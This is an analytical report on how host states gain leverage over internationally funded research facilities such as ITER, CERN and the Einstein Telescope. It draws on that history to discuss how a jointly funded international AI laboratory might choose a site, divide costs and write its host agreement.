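# How host countries gain leverage over internationally funded research facilities, and what this means for an international AI laboratory

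## What a host country controls

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Seven members pay for it: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Crews lowered the seventh of nine modules into the reactor pit on 25 and 26 November 2026, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Each module holds a slice of the reactor vessel, and crews must weld the slices into one sealed ring before the machine can run. The members cannot order that work to start. The French nuclear safety regulator, ASNR, stated in its report for 2025 that assembly of the vessel may begin only with its authorisation.

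States share the cost of a research facility when it needs more money or expertise than any one of them wants to supply. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the European Southern Observatory, whose telescopes are in Chile, both began this way. The country that provides the site gains powers beyond those that come with its share of the funding. These powers give it leverage, which is the ability to change what an organisation does by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold something it needs.

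### The actors, and two kinds of control

ITER's founding treaty distinguishes two host roles. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), which contains the draft treaty, names France as "Host State" and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, as "Host Party". France is not itself a member of ITER.

| Actor | At ITER | Main powers and duties |
|---|---|---|
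| Host state: the country where the facility stands | France | Applies its law to the site, licenses the reactor, takes over the machine for dismantling at the end |
| Host party: the member that answers for the site in the treaty | Euratom | Provides the site and its services, pays the largest share, must agree to Council decisions on safety and licensing |
| Other funders | China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, United States | Pay, build components, vote |
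| The organisation | ITER Organization | Signs contracts, holds property, holds the nuclear licence |
| The council | Representatives of the seven members | Appoints the director-general, sets the budget, directs the project |
| The director-general | Pietro Barabaschi, since 2022 | Runs the organisation and answers for nuclear safety under French licensing conditions |

Formal control is the right to decide under the treaty, through votes and ownership, while practical control is the ability to make something happen or to stop it. At ITER the two differ sharply, and the host side looks weak if judged by votes alone. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the other members 9.1%, according to the ITER Organization's annual safety report, *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). Yet the draft voting rules of 2006 gave Euratom,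 the European member, only three of nine votes during construction. Decisions needed six votes, so the other six members could together outvote it. France, the host country, is not a member and has no vote of its own.

Even if all seven ITER members voted to close the vessel, the welders could not lawfully begin without approval from ASNR, the French nuclear safety regulator. ASNR can only allow or refuse work under nuclear safety law. It cannot appoint a director-general, choose an experiment or make India deliver a part. French law also makes it independent of ministers, so a French government losing an argument over ITER's budget could not simply instruct it to refuse. Some of what looks like the host government's leverage therefore belongs to the country's legal system, which the government only partly controls.

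### Five sources of leverage

A host country's control begins with land and utilities. ITER occupies about 180 hectares beside an existing French nuclear research centre and gets its electricity through a station of the national grid operator. Other members' contributions also depend on French infrastructure. In 2025, a 330-tonne test chamber from China travelled by road for five nights from an inland sea near Marseille to the site. The treaty requires Euratom to provide the support the site needs, and a French body, Agence ITER-France, does so on Euratom's behalf.

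Local law and courts matter even to an organisation with immunity, meaning protection from a country's courts or from enforcement of their judgments. ITER and its staff have immunity, but Article 14 of the treaty requires the organisation to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation, health at work, licensing and the environment. Under the 2006 draft, the immunities do not weaken that duty. Because Article 14 refers to the "applicable" laws without giving a date, France can change the rules that bind ITER by changing its general nuclear law, without reopening the treaty. France did this in February 2012, more than four years after the treaty took effect, when an order set general rules for all French nuclear installations, and ITER follows them.

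Rules on entry and staffing give the host leverage over a facility's daily work. The ITER Organization employed 1,311 people directly at the end of 2025, and about 6,000 people took part in work on the site during the year. France sets the terms on which those from outside the European Union may enter, live and work there, subject to its commitments in its agreement with the organisation. French regulation also shaped the staffing plan. The negotiators expected about half the staff to be direct employees and the rest to be on loan from the members, but they reserved for direct employees any post where French rules favour continuity.

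A host country's practical control is easiest to see in safety licensing. France authorised the reactor by decree in November 2012, and its regulator, ASNR, inspected the site five times in 2025. A regulator's power to grant exemptions can matter as much as its power to refuse permission. In April 2026 ASNR agreed to exempt the vessel from French and European rules for pressure equipment, which regulators had designed around fission reactors. Barabaschi had made the exemption a priority soon after taking office in 2022, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). It still took more than three years. The Council, which has formal authority over the project, welcomed the resulting savings in time and cost two months later, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

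Money is the least straightforward of the five. A host usually pays more than the other members, and a threat to withhold 45.6% of a budget is stronger than a threat to withhold 9.1%. At ITER, though, the 45.6% comes from Europe as a whole, not from France alone, and the draft treaty lets only members other than the host party withdraw after ten years. France must also take responsibility for dismantling the radioactive machine when the experiments end, with help from a fund to which all the members contribute. If the host ended the project by withholding money, it would still have the machine on its own soil.

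### What the funders can withhold

Votes are the other members' most obvious check on the host. The 2006 draft requires unanimity to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change how costs are shared or give up the organisation's immunity. Any member, including one that pays 9.1%, can therefore block any of these decisions.

Members can also pay late or not at all. A member that leaves ITER still owes its contribution to construction, but the treaty provides only for mediation or another procedure that the parties to a dispute agree on. No court can compel a member to pay unless that member accepts the court's jurisdiction. Threatening to withhold money is a cruder form of leverage than voting, because carrying out the threat damages the project that the member has been paying for.

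Supplying components gives a member more leverage. ITER's negotiators planned for more than 80% of construction resources to arrive in kind, as equipment and staff instead of cash, and divided the machine into about 90 packages of work. Each member places the contracts for its packages through its own agency. The Council can reassign a package only with the consent of the members concerned, so the organisation cannot switch suppliers on its own. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that the European Union has broken off most cooperation with Moscow but still relies on Russian expertise and technology at ITER. Russia has one vote in nine and no control over the site, but its role as a supplier has protected its position because the host side has found it hard to do without Russia.

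A member's leverage from withholding equipment shrinks as the parts arrive. The United States delivered the last elements of ITER's central magnet in 2025, and Europe delivered its final section of the vacuum vessel in the autumn of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). A member that has delivered all its equipment can no longer leave the machine missing a component, but it can still withhold spare parts, specialists and its share of the running costs.

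The funders' strongest counterweight to a host is the option of choosing another site, but it is also the first they lose. By December 2003 the ITER negotiations had reached a stand-off between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. Europe won the site in June 2005 after promising, among other things, money for joint fusion research in Japan and support for a Japanese director-general. Since construction began, no member has been able to demand similar concessions in exchange for the site.

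### Why bargaining power moves once construction starts

The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and their host governments. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004), a mining company that has yet to invest can choose among several countries, or has skills that the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its shafts, it cannot move them, which gives the host leverage. Meanwhile the host learns the business, local competitors appear, and the profits flowing abroad begin to look excessive. The government then asks for higher taxes or, in the extreme case, seizes the mine.

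What economists call the hold-up problem arises when one party must make an investment that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, and the other party can reopen the terms afterwards. Suppose several states have spent €6 billion of an €8 billion budget on a machine that nobody can move, and the host then demands another €1 billion in contracts for local firms. Before construction, the funders would have compared that demand with offers from rival sites. Now the alternative is to write off most of the €6 billion and start again, so they will probably agree. Investors who foresee this may spend too little, or insist on safeguards before they spend anything.

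*Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) models the share of a resource's profits that a foreign company takes out of the host country. Up to a certain level, raising that share benefits both sides, because a better-paid company develops more of the resource. Above that level, the company gains and the host loses. The level falls as the host grows richer and more skilled, because it then needs the company less. Terms that suited the host at signing will therefore tend to look too generous to the company later, even if neither side has behaved badly.

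One remedy is a treaty that stops the host from changing the terms alone. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that investment treaties now protect companies so well that governments must get the first contract right, because they may not be able to change it later. ITER's founding treaty gives similar protection, since France cannot amend it alone. But Article 14 refers to French law without fixing the version that applies, so France can still change the rules ITER must follow by changing its own law. This gap is probably deliberate, because few countries would let foreigners run a nuclear installation under safety rules frozen at the date of signature.

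Vernon's prediction has a mixed record. It fits the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, mostly in mining and oil, but even then some companies did well. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in the country, got nothing. The pattern often did not appear in manufacturing. A study of foreign car makers in Mexico found that the government was strongest when the companies were entering and wanted access to its market, and that the companies gained power afterwards as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. Eden and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep Vernon's analysis of goals, resources and constraints but drop the assumption that the host always gains. Hosts gain the most power when the assets are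 fixed and the investor has little new to bring, and less when the investor can move or keeps supplying technology that the host cannot get elsewhere.

By that standard, ITER resembles the mine. It costs about €22 billion, and a module weighs some 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear. Perrier (2022), who heads the organisation's safety department, writes in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that joining even the first two vessel sections is "considered irreversible". But a host can profit from seizing a company's mine, and it is hard to see what France would gain by seizing an unfinished reactor for which Europe is paying nearly half. When the regulator refused permission to weld in January 2022, it raised technical objections and did not demand money or votes. The obsolescing bargain explains why the funders would lose a lot by resisting a host, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting the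 host to exploit them.

### Why the question arises for AI

Several proposals call for states to jointly finance a laboratory for frontier AI, meaning systems at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a "joint AI megaproject" among the options open to governments. It also explains that large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in one power-intensive data centre, and that developers usually keep the chips close together because communication over distance wastes time. A joint laboratory would therefore need land, a grid connection and a government willing to admit its staff, much as ITER does.

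An international AI laboratory would have an unusual mix of fixed and movable assets by Vernon's standard. Its buildings and power supply would be as fixed as a mine. Its chips could be shipped, although the host could block the shipment, and they age fast enough that the laboratory would need regular deliveries of new ones. Whoever controls the chip supply would therefore keep the kind of leverage that ITER's members lose when they hand over their last component. The laboratory's most valuable product would be its model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. These are easy to copy, so funders could keep copies outside the host country, which would make it easier for them to leave. But the host could also seize the weights, because they would be stored on machines within reach of its police. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, whereas a state that took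 over ITER's site would still need other members' specialists to run the reactor.

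## Choosing the site and paying for it

A government usually has to beat rival countries in a contest to host a facility before it can use any of a host's powers. The promises it makes to win limit what it can do afterwards, because the founders write many of them into agreements that the host cannot change alone. The contest also largely settles how much the host pays and how many of the jobs and contracts go to other countries.

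### ITER's two contests

A group of Canadian industrialists and academics made the first offer of a site for ITER in April 2001, according to ITER's *28 June 2005*, a short history of the decision. The site was Clarington, Ontario, which already had a nuclear power station. Spain proposed Vandellòs, on the coast south of Tarragona, in 2002. Japan proposed Rokkasho, a nuclear industrial site in the north of its main island, and France proposed Cadarache.

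The European Union had two candidates of its own and had to choose between them first. On 26 November 2003, its research ministers voted unanimously for Cadarache. Spain received the European Domestic Agency, the office responsible for the components that Europe supplies to ITER. This compensated Spain at little expense, because Europe needed such an office somewhere and putting it in Spain took nothing from the other members. The office would also last as long as Europe kept supplying parts. The Canadian group withdrew in December, leaving Cadarache and Rokkasho as the remaining candidates.

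Ministers from the six ITER members met in Reston, Virginia, in December 2003 and failed to agree on a site. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) reported that China and Russia supported the European site, Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one. With Europe and Japan each backing its own site, the members were split three to three. Critics of Cadarache pointed out that it lies about 100 kilometres from the port where the largest components would arrive, and experts also examined the earthquake risk. Talks continued in Vienna in February 2004 and at further meetings in June, but technical comparison did not change any government's position.

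Each camp tried to win over one member from the other, which would have given it a four-to-two majority. ITER's account for the twentieth anniversary of the negotiations describes such a majority as normal in politics but undesirable for this project. It was risky because every member was going to build parts of the machine, and an outvoted member could have delivered them late or left before signing.

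In November 2004 the European side suggested building ITER with China and Russia alone. ITER's account calls this "part threat, part actual prospect" and credits it with a sobering effect. Carrying out the threat would have been expensive. Under the cost shares agreed the following year, Europe, China and Russia together covered 70% of construction, so without the other three partners they would have had to find another 30%, about €1.4 billion of an estimated €4.57 billion. Japan also had reason to settle. Yasuo Shimomura, who led the international ITER team, told Physics Today that more delay would have seriously harmed both ITER and fusion research.

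The negotiators broke the deadlock by settling the terms before the site. In May 2005 Europe and Japan agreed what the host would pay and what the losing candidate would receive, according to the Max Planck Institute of Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005). They named the host on 28 June, in Moscow. A government that doesn't know whether it will host or lose has reason to make both sets of terms tolerable. Europe and Japan probably had a fair idea by May which of them would host, which would have weakened this incentive, but the order of decisions still meant that Japan had its compensation in writing before it gave up its site.

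### What Japan received

The European Commission's 2006 proposal sets out the main terms. Europe and Japan would each contribute €339 million to joint fusion projects in Japan, known as the Broader Approach. Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general. It would also transfer equipment orders worth about 10% of ITER's construction costs from its own share to Japanese suppliers, and accept more Japanese staff than Japan's 10% contribution would justify. *France Designated as ITER Site* (2005) gives the staff quotas: 40% for the host, 20% for Japan and 10% for each of the other four members.

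*Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* (Times Higher Education, 2005) reports two further promises, that some headquarters functions could go to Japan and that Europe would back Japan as the site of a demonstration reactor if the partners ever agreed to build one together.

Europe undertook to spend roughly €800 million in Japan or with Japanese firms. This included €457 million in contracts, which is ten per cent of €4.57 billion, and €339 million for Europe's half of the Broader Approach. Japan's own obligations came to almost exactly the same amount, with €457 million for ITER and €339 million for the joint projects. Japanese companies had to deliver equipment in return for the contracts, but the work gave Japan industrial experience that it would otherwise have had to pay for.

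The concessions differ in how long they last. The joint projects included plans for a smaller companion to ITER, a computing centre and a centre for running experiments remotely, which would all stay in Japan whatever happened at Cadarache. Japanese firms will keep the skills they gain from the contracts after the orders end. The directorship is a less lasting gain, because support for a first candidate does not bind anyone when the post next falls vacant, and the current director, Pietro Barabaschi, is Italian. The promise about the demonstration reactor required nothing of Europe in 2005 and will benefit Japan only if an international project follows ITER.

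### How the members divided the bill

Under the June 2005 formula, the host would pay 50% and the other five members 10% each. India joined in December 2005 on the same 10%, which brought the total to 110%.

With India, the members' promised shares added up to 110%, so the negotiators divided each share by 1.1. Euratom's went from 50% to 5/11 (45.5%), and each other member's went from 10% to 1/11 (9.1%). The negotiators then created a reserve equal to a tenth of the initial construction estimate. The Council could call on it only by unanimous decision, and the members would fund it by the same formula. If the Council called on all of it, Euratom would pay another 4.5% of the estimate and each other member another 0.9%, bringing them back to 50% and 10%. India's entry therefore gave the project a reserve for overruns without raising any member's original ceiling.

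| Member | First construction share | Share of the initial estimate if the reserve is used | Share of running and dismantling costs | Staff quota agreed in June 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 5/11 (45.5%) | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| Japan | 1/11 (9.1%) | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| United States | 1/11 (9.1%) | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| China, Russia, South Korea (each) | 1/11 (9.1%) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| India | 1/11 (9.1%) | 10% | 10% | None: joined later |

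The 10% cushion, €457 million on the original estimate of €4.57 billion, was far too small for a project that now costs about €22 billion. Because Europe had promised a percentage, its bill rose with the total, from about €2.3 billion (half of the original estimate) to about €10 billion (45.6% of €22 billion). Some of that increase is inflation, since the first figure is in 2000 prices. Even so, a bidder that wins a site by promising the largest percentage of the cost also accepts the largest part of any overrun.

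France pays part of Europe's share directly. The Max Planck Institute of Plasma Physics put the cost of the site at 20% of the total, with France paying half. That fits the Commission's rule that the European budget would cover no more than 40% of construction, which leaves 10% of the total, out of Europe's share, for others to pay. On the 2005 estimate, France was offering about €460 million for the site, roughly as much as Japan was paying for its whole membership.

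Euratom's share of the costs falls to 34% once the machine runs. The 2005 estimate of running costs was €265 million a year, including money set aside for dismantling. Euratom would pay about €90 million of that, compared with about €120 million under the construction formula. The share is probably lower because the host region gains most from construction spending, whereas all the members share the results of the experiments. The lower share also makes the project less dependent on the host side's money in the years when the other members have no more components to withhold.

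Members pay for dismantling in the same percentages, so those other than Euratom contribute 66% of the dismantling fund. France receives this fund along with the plant after a five-year shutdown phase, and will probably have to pay the difference if the work costs more than the fund holds. This liability is a cost of hosting that is not included in the construction shares, and it gives France a good reason to care how the organisation builds and runs the machine.

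### Geneva and its voters

CERN's founders chose their site with much less trouble. Denmark, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland offered sites, and the provisional council picked Geneva in October 1952. CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice to Geneva's central position in Europe, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organisations already in the city. The Dutch made a serious bid for a site near Arnhem, according to Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for subatomic physics. Switzerland's three rivals withdrew their proposals at the last minute, and France was content with a French-speaking city, according to Genève internationale's *Chapter 14*.

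The losing countries received little compared with the loser in the ITER negotiations. Copenhagen hosted theoretical work while the Geneva laboratory was being prepared, which may have softened the result for Denmark. But less was also at stake. The Netherlands agreed to pay only 3.65% of CERN's costs, and the members had not split into two blocs backing rival sites. Choosing Switzerland, a small neutral country, also meant that no large member had to accept another as host.

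Geneva's voters still had to approve the laboratory. In May 1953 the municipal council of Meyrin, the village where CERN would stand, debated what to advise the cantonal government. Some councillors feared heavier traffic and the loss of farmland (Archives de la commune de Meyrin, *1954. Le CERN s'installe à Meyrin*, 2023), but the council supported the laboratory by 13 votes to 1, with one abstention. In the cantonal referendum that June, 69% voted for the laboratory (16,539 to 7,332).

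If the vote had gone against the laboratory, the founders would have lost a site and about eight months. They had built nothing and had not yet signed the founding convention, which Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* dates to 1 July 1953. Digging began on 17 May 1954. Local people therefore had the most power over CERN when using it would have done the least damage. The vote also helped the founders by making it harder for a later Swiss government to argue that the public had never accepted the laboratory.

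### Bidding for the Einstein Telescope

European governments are competing to host the Einstein Telescope, a planned underground observatory for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes produce. The Dutch government's *Einstein Telescope* gives a construction cost of €2.3 billion and an expected building period of 2028 to 2035 if the telescope is built in the Meuse-Rhine region, where the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany meet. The other candidates are Sardinia and Lusatia, in the German state of Saxony.

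This contest looks more like an auction than ITER's did, because the bidders have announced how much they would contribute before agreeing on what a host should pay. The Netherlands has reserved €870 million for construction and another €58 million for preparation, according to the Dutch government's *Einstein Telescope in border region step closer* (2024). Flanders has raised its pledge to €500 million. Belga's *Flanders and Saxony sign cooperation deal on Einstein Telescope bid* reports that its minister-president, Matthias Diependaele, openly said the money was meant to make the bid more credible. Wallonia has added €200 million, according to Observant's *More funding for the Einstein Telescope* (2025). These construction pledges total €1.57 billion, or 68% of the Dutch cost estimate. North Rhine-Westphalia, the German partner, intends to contribute substantially if the federal government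 does the same, according to Einstein Telescope EMR, the project office for the Meuse-Rhine bid.

Italy has pledged about €950 million over nine years of construction, according to INGV's *The Scientific Context*. Sardinia's regional government has allocated another €350 million, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Science Summit at Su Gologone*. The Italian offer therefore totals €1.3 billion, or 57% of the same estimate. Some of this money may not go to the telescope, since the region is also funding a laboratory near the proposed site. Saxony had not confirmed a sum by June 2026.

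These pledges are worth less to the project than their total suggests. Italy's national money is available only if the telescope goes to Sardinia, according to Einstein Telescope EMR's *Italian government sets aside funds for construction phase Einstein Telescope* (2023), and Wallonia's only if it goes to the Meuse-Rhine region. Once a site is chosen, the other bidders' offers lapse, and the winner must persuade the losing governments to help pay the remaining third or more. The pledges are also sums of money, not percentages of the cost like ITER's, so nobody has yet agreed who would cover an overrun.

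The telescope's design has become part of the bargaining. It could be a single triangle with 10-kilometre arms or two L-shaped detectors far apart. Vels (2026), in *Einstein telescope debate*, explains that two detectors can separate local disturbances from real signals and help show where a wave came from, whereas a triangle lets researchers measure the instrument's own noise very precisely. Two sites also let more countries host and benefit, but they require more coordination on money and decisions than a triangle, which can be run by one administration.

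Saxony and Sardinia signed a memorandum in January 2026, and on 17 July their research institutions agreed to submit a joint bid for two detectors, according to TU Dresden's *Einstein Telescope* (2026). The Meuse-Rhine partners kept to the triangular design for longer. As late as September, the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken Einstein Telescope* (2026) called winning the telescope for the region a cabinet priority. In late November, the Netherlands, Flanders and North Rhine-Westphalia wrote to Italy proposing one L-shaped detector in their region and one in Sardinia, according to Sardegna Live's *Einstein Telescope, prende quota l'ipotesi della doppia L con la Sardegna*. BRF's *Einstein-Teleskop* reports that the Meuse-Rhine project office began studying an L-shaped design in the same weeks.

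Italy gains most from this change. Sardinia is now in both two-site proposals, so Italy can compare partners, while Saxony could lose its place to Meuse-Rhine, which has €1.57 billion in pledges. Together, Meuse-Rhine and Sardinia would have €2.87 billion in pledges, more than the current cost estimate. But some governments would probably not pay their full pledges for half a telescope, and two sites might cost more than one.

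The bidders will also help to choose the winner. The Dutch government says that a Board of Government Representatives will decide in 2027. L'Unione Sarda's *Einstein Telescope* listed Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium among the board's nine members in January 2026, with Germany as an observer. Belga instead says that an independent scientific committee will decide. Governments will probably make the decision on the advice of scientists. If so, the result will depend partly on what the bidders offer to members without a site of their own, as it did for ITER.

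### Choices for a negotiator

An auction brings in money and quickly shows which governments are serious. It also weakens the other members' leverage if the host pays most of the cost. If the host pays 68%, for example, the others have only 32% to withhold. They could accept that in return for limits on the host's votes, as ITER's members did when they gave Euratom three votes in nine. A high cash offer is also weak evidence of how the host will later use its courts, border controls or regulators, and the same is true of the bids for EU AI gigafactories.

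Negotiation lets the parties trade posts, contracts and projects as well as money, but ITER's negotiation took eighteen months. A delay that long would hurt an international AI laboratory more than it hurt ITER, because the laboratory's chips would age and competing developers would keep training new models. A sensible compromise would be for the funders to follow the order ITER's parties used in May 2005 and agree the terms for any host before choosing one. The terms would include entry for staff and limits on interference, and only governments that accepted them would be invited to bid.

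Splitting a facility between two countries reduces a host's leverage only if each site can work without the other. A government's threat to close its site then loses much of its force, because the other site would keep running. If the facility needs both sites, either government can stop it. An AI laboratory with a copy of its weights and enough chips in each country could survive a shutdown by either host, but a second government would then be able to seize the weights.

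The losing bidder's compensation should be settled before the vote, because the winner has little reason to be generous afterwards. In June 2026, Flanders and Saxony signed a declaration promising closer cooperation between their universities and joint research connected with the telescope. Those promises are much vaguer than the sums, quotas and contracts that Japan obtained. A losing bidder would do best to ask for things it can keep on its own territory. For an AI laboratory, the closest equivalent to the Broader Approach would be a jointly funded data centre in the losing country, which would keep much of its value even if relations with the host broke down.

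## Choosing the legal form and writing the host agreement

The founders of a research facility need a legal body that can own it and sign a contract with the host state. This contract, called a host agreement or headquarters agreement, sets out the promises that won the host the site, such as free land or easy entry for staff. The body's legal form determines which law applies by default, and the host agreement replaces that law on the points it covers.

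### Three legal forms

CERN is a treaty organisation, a legal person under international law that is separate from its members. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company owned by research bodies that the participating governments choose. The European Spallation Source, a neutron source in Lund, Sweden, used to study materials, is a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form that the European Union created by regulation in 2009.

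| | Treaty organisation (CERN) | Company under host law (European XFEL) | ERIC (European Spallation Source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the facility | CERN, on land that the hosts supply | The company, on land that Germany supplies | The consortium |
| Law where the founding texts are silent | Each host's law on its own part of the site | German law | EU law, then Swedish law |
| Who can dissolve it | The members by agreement; it also ends if fewer than five remain | The shareholders, if none votes against | The members' assembly; the European Commission can also revoke its founding decision after a serious breach |
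| Time to set up | 2 years 7 months, from interim agreement to treaty in force | 5 years 2 months, from preparatory memorandum to signature | About 6 years, from the choice of Lund to the Commission's decision |
| Host's payments and votes | One vote per member, whatever it pays | Votes in proportion to construction contributions | The statutes set the votes; Sweden pays 35% of construction and Denmark, its co-host, 12.5% |

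The treaty form gives the host the least formal control. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) could not take effect until Switzerland had ratified it, but it then gave Switzerland one vote, like every other member. Contributions follow national income, so hosting does not raise a country's contribution. France became the second host in 1965, and Pintat's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2015) records a senator's complaint that France paid 15.39% of the budget but had no more say than any other member. However, France also had about 40% of the permanent staff.

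If CERN's members dissolve it, Switzerland must carry out the liquidation because it hosts the seat, but any surplus goes to the members in proportion to what they have paid. The members can also move the seat by a two-thirds majority, though only to the site of another CERN laboratory. CERN built its second laboratory next to the first, mostly in France, so the members could move the seat from Switzerland to France but not to a third country.

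Germany hosts European XFEL, and its financial contribution gives it votes. The company has €25,000 of share capital, and each euro carries one vote, according to the convention and articles of association in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bekanntmachung des Übereinkommens über den Bau und Betrieb einer Europäischen Freie-Elektronen-Röntgenlaseranlage* (2014). The governments pledged €1,036 million for construction, of which Germany's €580 million was 56% and Russia's €250 million was 24%. On those figures, Germany could pass any ordinary decision alone, unless shareholders from more than half of the countries voted against it. The budget, the procurement rules and the appointment of directors need 77% of the capital. The countries other than Russia account for only 75.9%, so Russia could block these decisions by itself, as the negotiators probably knew.

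German law governs the company except where the convention provides otherwise, and council decisions on safety, permits and the environment may not violate that law. None of the convention's 17 articles makes the premises inviolable, meaning that host authorities would need the organisation's consent to enter. German police can therefore enter on the same terms as at any other company. The partners' main protection is that even the smallest shareholder can stop Germany from amending the articles of association or dissolving the company. The convention for FAIR, another accelerator facility in Germany, contains the same clause on German law (the text is reproduced in Uradni list, Slovenia's official gazette).

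A European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) gives Sweden, as host, less leverage than a company does, because Sweden cannot change an EU regulation on its own. Swedish law still applies to matters the regulation does not cover. The form suits projects that European governments intend to control, since the seat must be in an EU member state or a country associated with the EU's research programme, and these countries must together hold most of the votes.

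European XFEL took longer to set up than CERN, even though registering a company is much quicker than ratifying a treaty. Its governments wanted a convention as well as a company, and they had to negotiate the design and the funding whatever legal form they chose. The European Spallation Source was able to start construction before its ERIC took over in 2015 because a Swedish company ran the project until then. Partners in a hurry could do the same, but they would be negotiating the permanent terms while a company under the host's law already held the contracts.

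### CERN's agreements with two hosts

CERN lists nine agreements and leases that govern its relations with France and Switzerland. The most important are the 1955 agreement with Switzerland, the 1965 agreement with France (revised in 1972), and a 1965 convention between the two governments about the border that runs through the site. The European Space Agency and France have tried to avoid accumulating so many documents by covering privileges and immunities at all the agency's French sites in one recent headquarters agreement, which the Assemblée nationale has published.

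CERN signed its agreement with Switzerland on 11 June 1955, almost thirteen months after digging began. By the logic of the obsolescing bargain, this was a bad time for CERN to negotiate. Switzerland still granted favourable terms, which suggests that a host with a reputation to build may not use its leverage.

The table sets out how the main clauses could read if either side had its way. CERN's texts mostly fall between the two.

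| Clause | Wording that favours the host | Wording that favours the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Fixed-term lease; land and buildings return to the host without payment | Free use for as long as the organisation exists; the host pays for buildings it takes back |
| Premises | Officials may enter after giving notice | Officials may enter only with the director-general's express consent |
| Archives | Protects files kept on the site | Protects all documents and data, wherever they are and whoever holds them |
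| Taxes | Exempts "official activities", which the host's tax office interprets | Lists the exempt taxes and activities; an arbitrator decides doubtful cases |
| Utilities | No clause, or supply on ordinary commercial terms | Guarantees supply with the priority of a hospital; no disconnection during a dispute |
| Emergency entry | The host decides what counts as an emergency | Presumes consent only for fire or danger to life; officials leave when the danger ends |
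| Local law | Host law governs all activities unless the agreement provides otherwise | The organisation's own rules prevail on its site |
| Disputes | Host courts, or arbitration if both sides agree to it | Either side can start binding arbitration, and an outsider fills any empty seat on the tribunal |
| Termination | Either side can end the agreement at short notice | Notice lasts at least as long as building a replacement would take |

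### Land, premises and archives

The two hosts provide CERN's land free of charge. In 2007 it covered 112 hectares in Switzerland and 490 in France (Gröniger-Voss, 2007, *CERN An Intergovernmental Organization*). France leases its part to CERN and has protected its claim to get the land back. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), if Switzerland has to liquidate CERN, it must respect France's preferential rights over the leased land. The members would share any surplus, but they probably could not sell the French site to the highest bidder.

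Getting the land back can also burden the host. Germany must pay any cost of dismantling European XFEL above twice the average annual operating budget, which limits what the other countries pay. Partners in any facility that is expensive to remove would be wise to ask for a similar limit.

CERN's protection against entry by officials is strongest in Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955) bars Swiss officials from entering the grounds or buildings without the express consent of the director-general or an authorised representative. France gave similar protection in 1965, and CERN promised not to shelter anyone the courts were seeking (Monteil, 1966, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*).

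The 1972 revision narrowed the inviolability clause in CERN's agreement with France. Until then, CERN's French land was a fenced area accessible only from Switzerland (Google Arts & Culture, *Signature France-CERN Conseil Juin 1972*). The second laboratory needed another 411 hectares in France, with access from the French side. France then limited inviolability to buildings, fenced land and underground installations (Taittinger 1972, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*). Without asking permission, French police could cross an open field above the accelerator but could not enter the tunnel 40 metres below. CERN lost very little, because the machine was underground and France had no other reason to keep its officials off farmland.

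The Swiss agreement also makes inviolable all documents that CERN owns or holds. A separate clause protects CERN's property from search, requisition and confiscation, wherever it is and whoever holds it. These two clauses would matter more to an AI laboratory than the one on buildings. Model weights are arguably both documents and property, but negotiators in 1955 were thinking of paper, and a laboratory that relied on their wording would risk a dispute over whether it covers weights. The laboratory's own agreement should name weights, backups and access keys, and cover copies in commercial data centres. Even with these terms, a seizure would be unlawful but no harder to carry out.

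### Security and emergencies

The most important exception to CERN's protection is Article 26 of the Swiss agreement, under which nothing in the agreement affects the Swiss government's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) for the security of Switzerland. The government judges for itself when it needs to use this right. It must then contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow, so that the two can agree how to protect CERN's interests, but it does not have to wait for consent. Read literally, the exception could override every other protection in the agreement, including the ban on entry. The agreement with France has a similar clause.

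Article 26 has also been used outside national defence. According to CERN, France, Switzerland and CERN cited it in the preamble to their later agreement on radiation protection and the safety of CERN's installations. CERN agreed to that use, but a less cooperative host could use the same broad wording against the organisation. Negotiators who cannot persuade a host to drop its security clause could ask for written reasons, a time limit on any measure and a quick review by the arbitrators.

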